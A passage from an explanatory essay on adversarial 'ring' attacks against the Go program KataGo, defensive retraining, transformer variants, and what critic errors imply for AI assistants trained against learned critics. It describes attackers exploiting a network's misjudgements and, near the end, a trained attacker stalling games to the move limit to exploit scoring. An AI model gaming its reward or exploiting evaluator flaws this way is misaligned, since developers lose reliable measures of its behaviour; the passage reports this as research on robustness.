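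Another attacker, which had never played against the intermediate defenders, beat the final defender in 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's compute. When the defender used 4,096 visits, the attacker won only 4%. The defence had therefore made a new attack harder to carry out against deep search. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

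All nine attackers used rings that differed mainly in size, location and the stones inside. People can handle these variations without a new idea, but the networks did not generalize smoothly from one to the next. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that training could fix, or a huge number of misjudgements that new attackers would keep finding. The experiments so far look more like the second case. Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might produce a full defence.

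### Changing the network

KataGo's developer had suggested that the cause might be its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer, a type of network that can compare distant points directly, on its own self-play games. A ring attacker beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 visits. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program may explore little against an opponent with the same strengths and reasoning. A much deeper transformer might still do better.

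*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tests a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This mixed network lowered the probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the test used only 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and both of the networks compared had learned from human games instead of self-play. KataGo's defended networks also did well against old attacks, so the result does not show how the mixed network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

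### Errors that need someone else to expose them

In most of the other loops, optimizing the policy leads it to actions that the critic overestimates. Underestimates can last indefinitely, because a robot may never try a good grasp that its critic underrates. The robot then misses a possible improvement, but the underestimate does not make it fail.

Self-play did not expose KataGo's overestimate, though by the same reasoning it should have. Building a ring loses the game only if the opponent surrounds it, and an opponent with the same critic rarely does, so exposing the error required an opponent who evaluated the position differently.

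The Go result therefore carries over best to systems where someone other than the policy chooses part of the situation. Users choose the questions that the household assistant answers. If no rater ever sees a question about cleaning an aquarium, the critic can stay wrong about aquariums through any number of rounds. A user who deliberately searches for questions that produce bad answers is in much the same position as the Go attacker.

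The win rates do not carry over to assistants. An opponent trained specifically to beat one frozen program achieved the 97% success rate, and most users aren't trying to make an assistant fail. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. This also shows that several years of ordinary use can leave rare errors undiscovered.

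The Go experiments probably understate the problem of critic error in loops that use a frozen critic or self-generated labels. In these loops, the policy itself trains against the critic's mistakes, so no separate attacker is needed to exploit them. These loops also lack real outcomes like the game results that corrected KataGo once its games started from the right positions.

Even in Go, a policy can exploit a flaw in how the developers apply the rules. While training the stone-giving attacker, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was dragging out many games to the 900-move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. They worried that it might learn to stall in positions it would lose if play continued. Counting these games as losses cut the share of games that reached the limit from 59% to 22%. The share fell to zero only when they penalized such games more than any ordinary loss.
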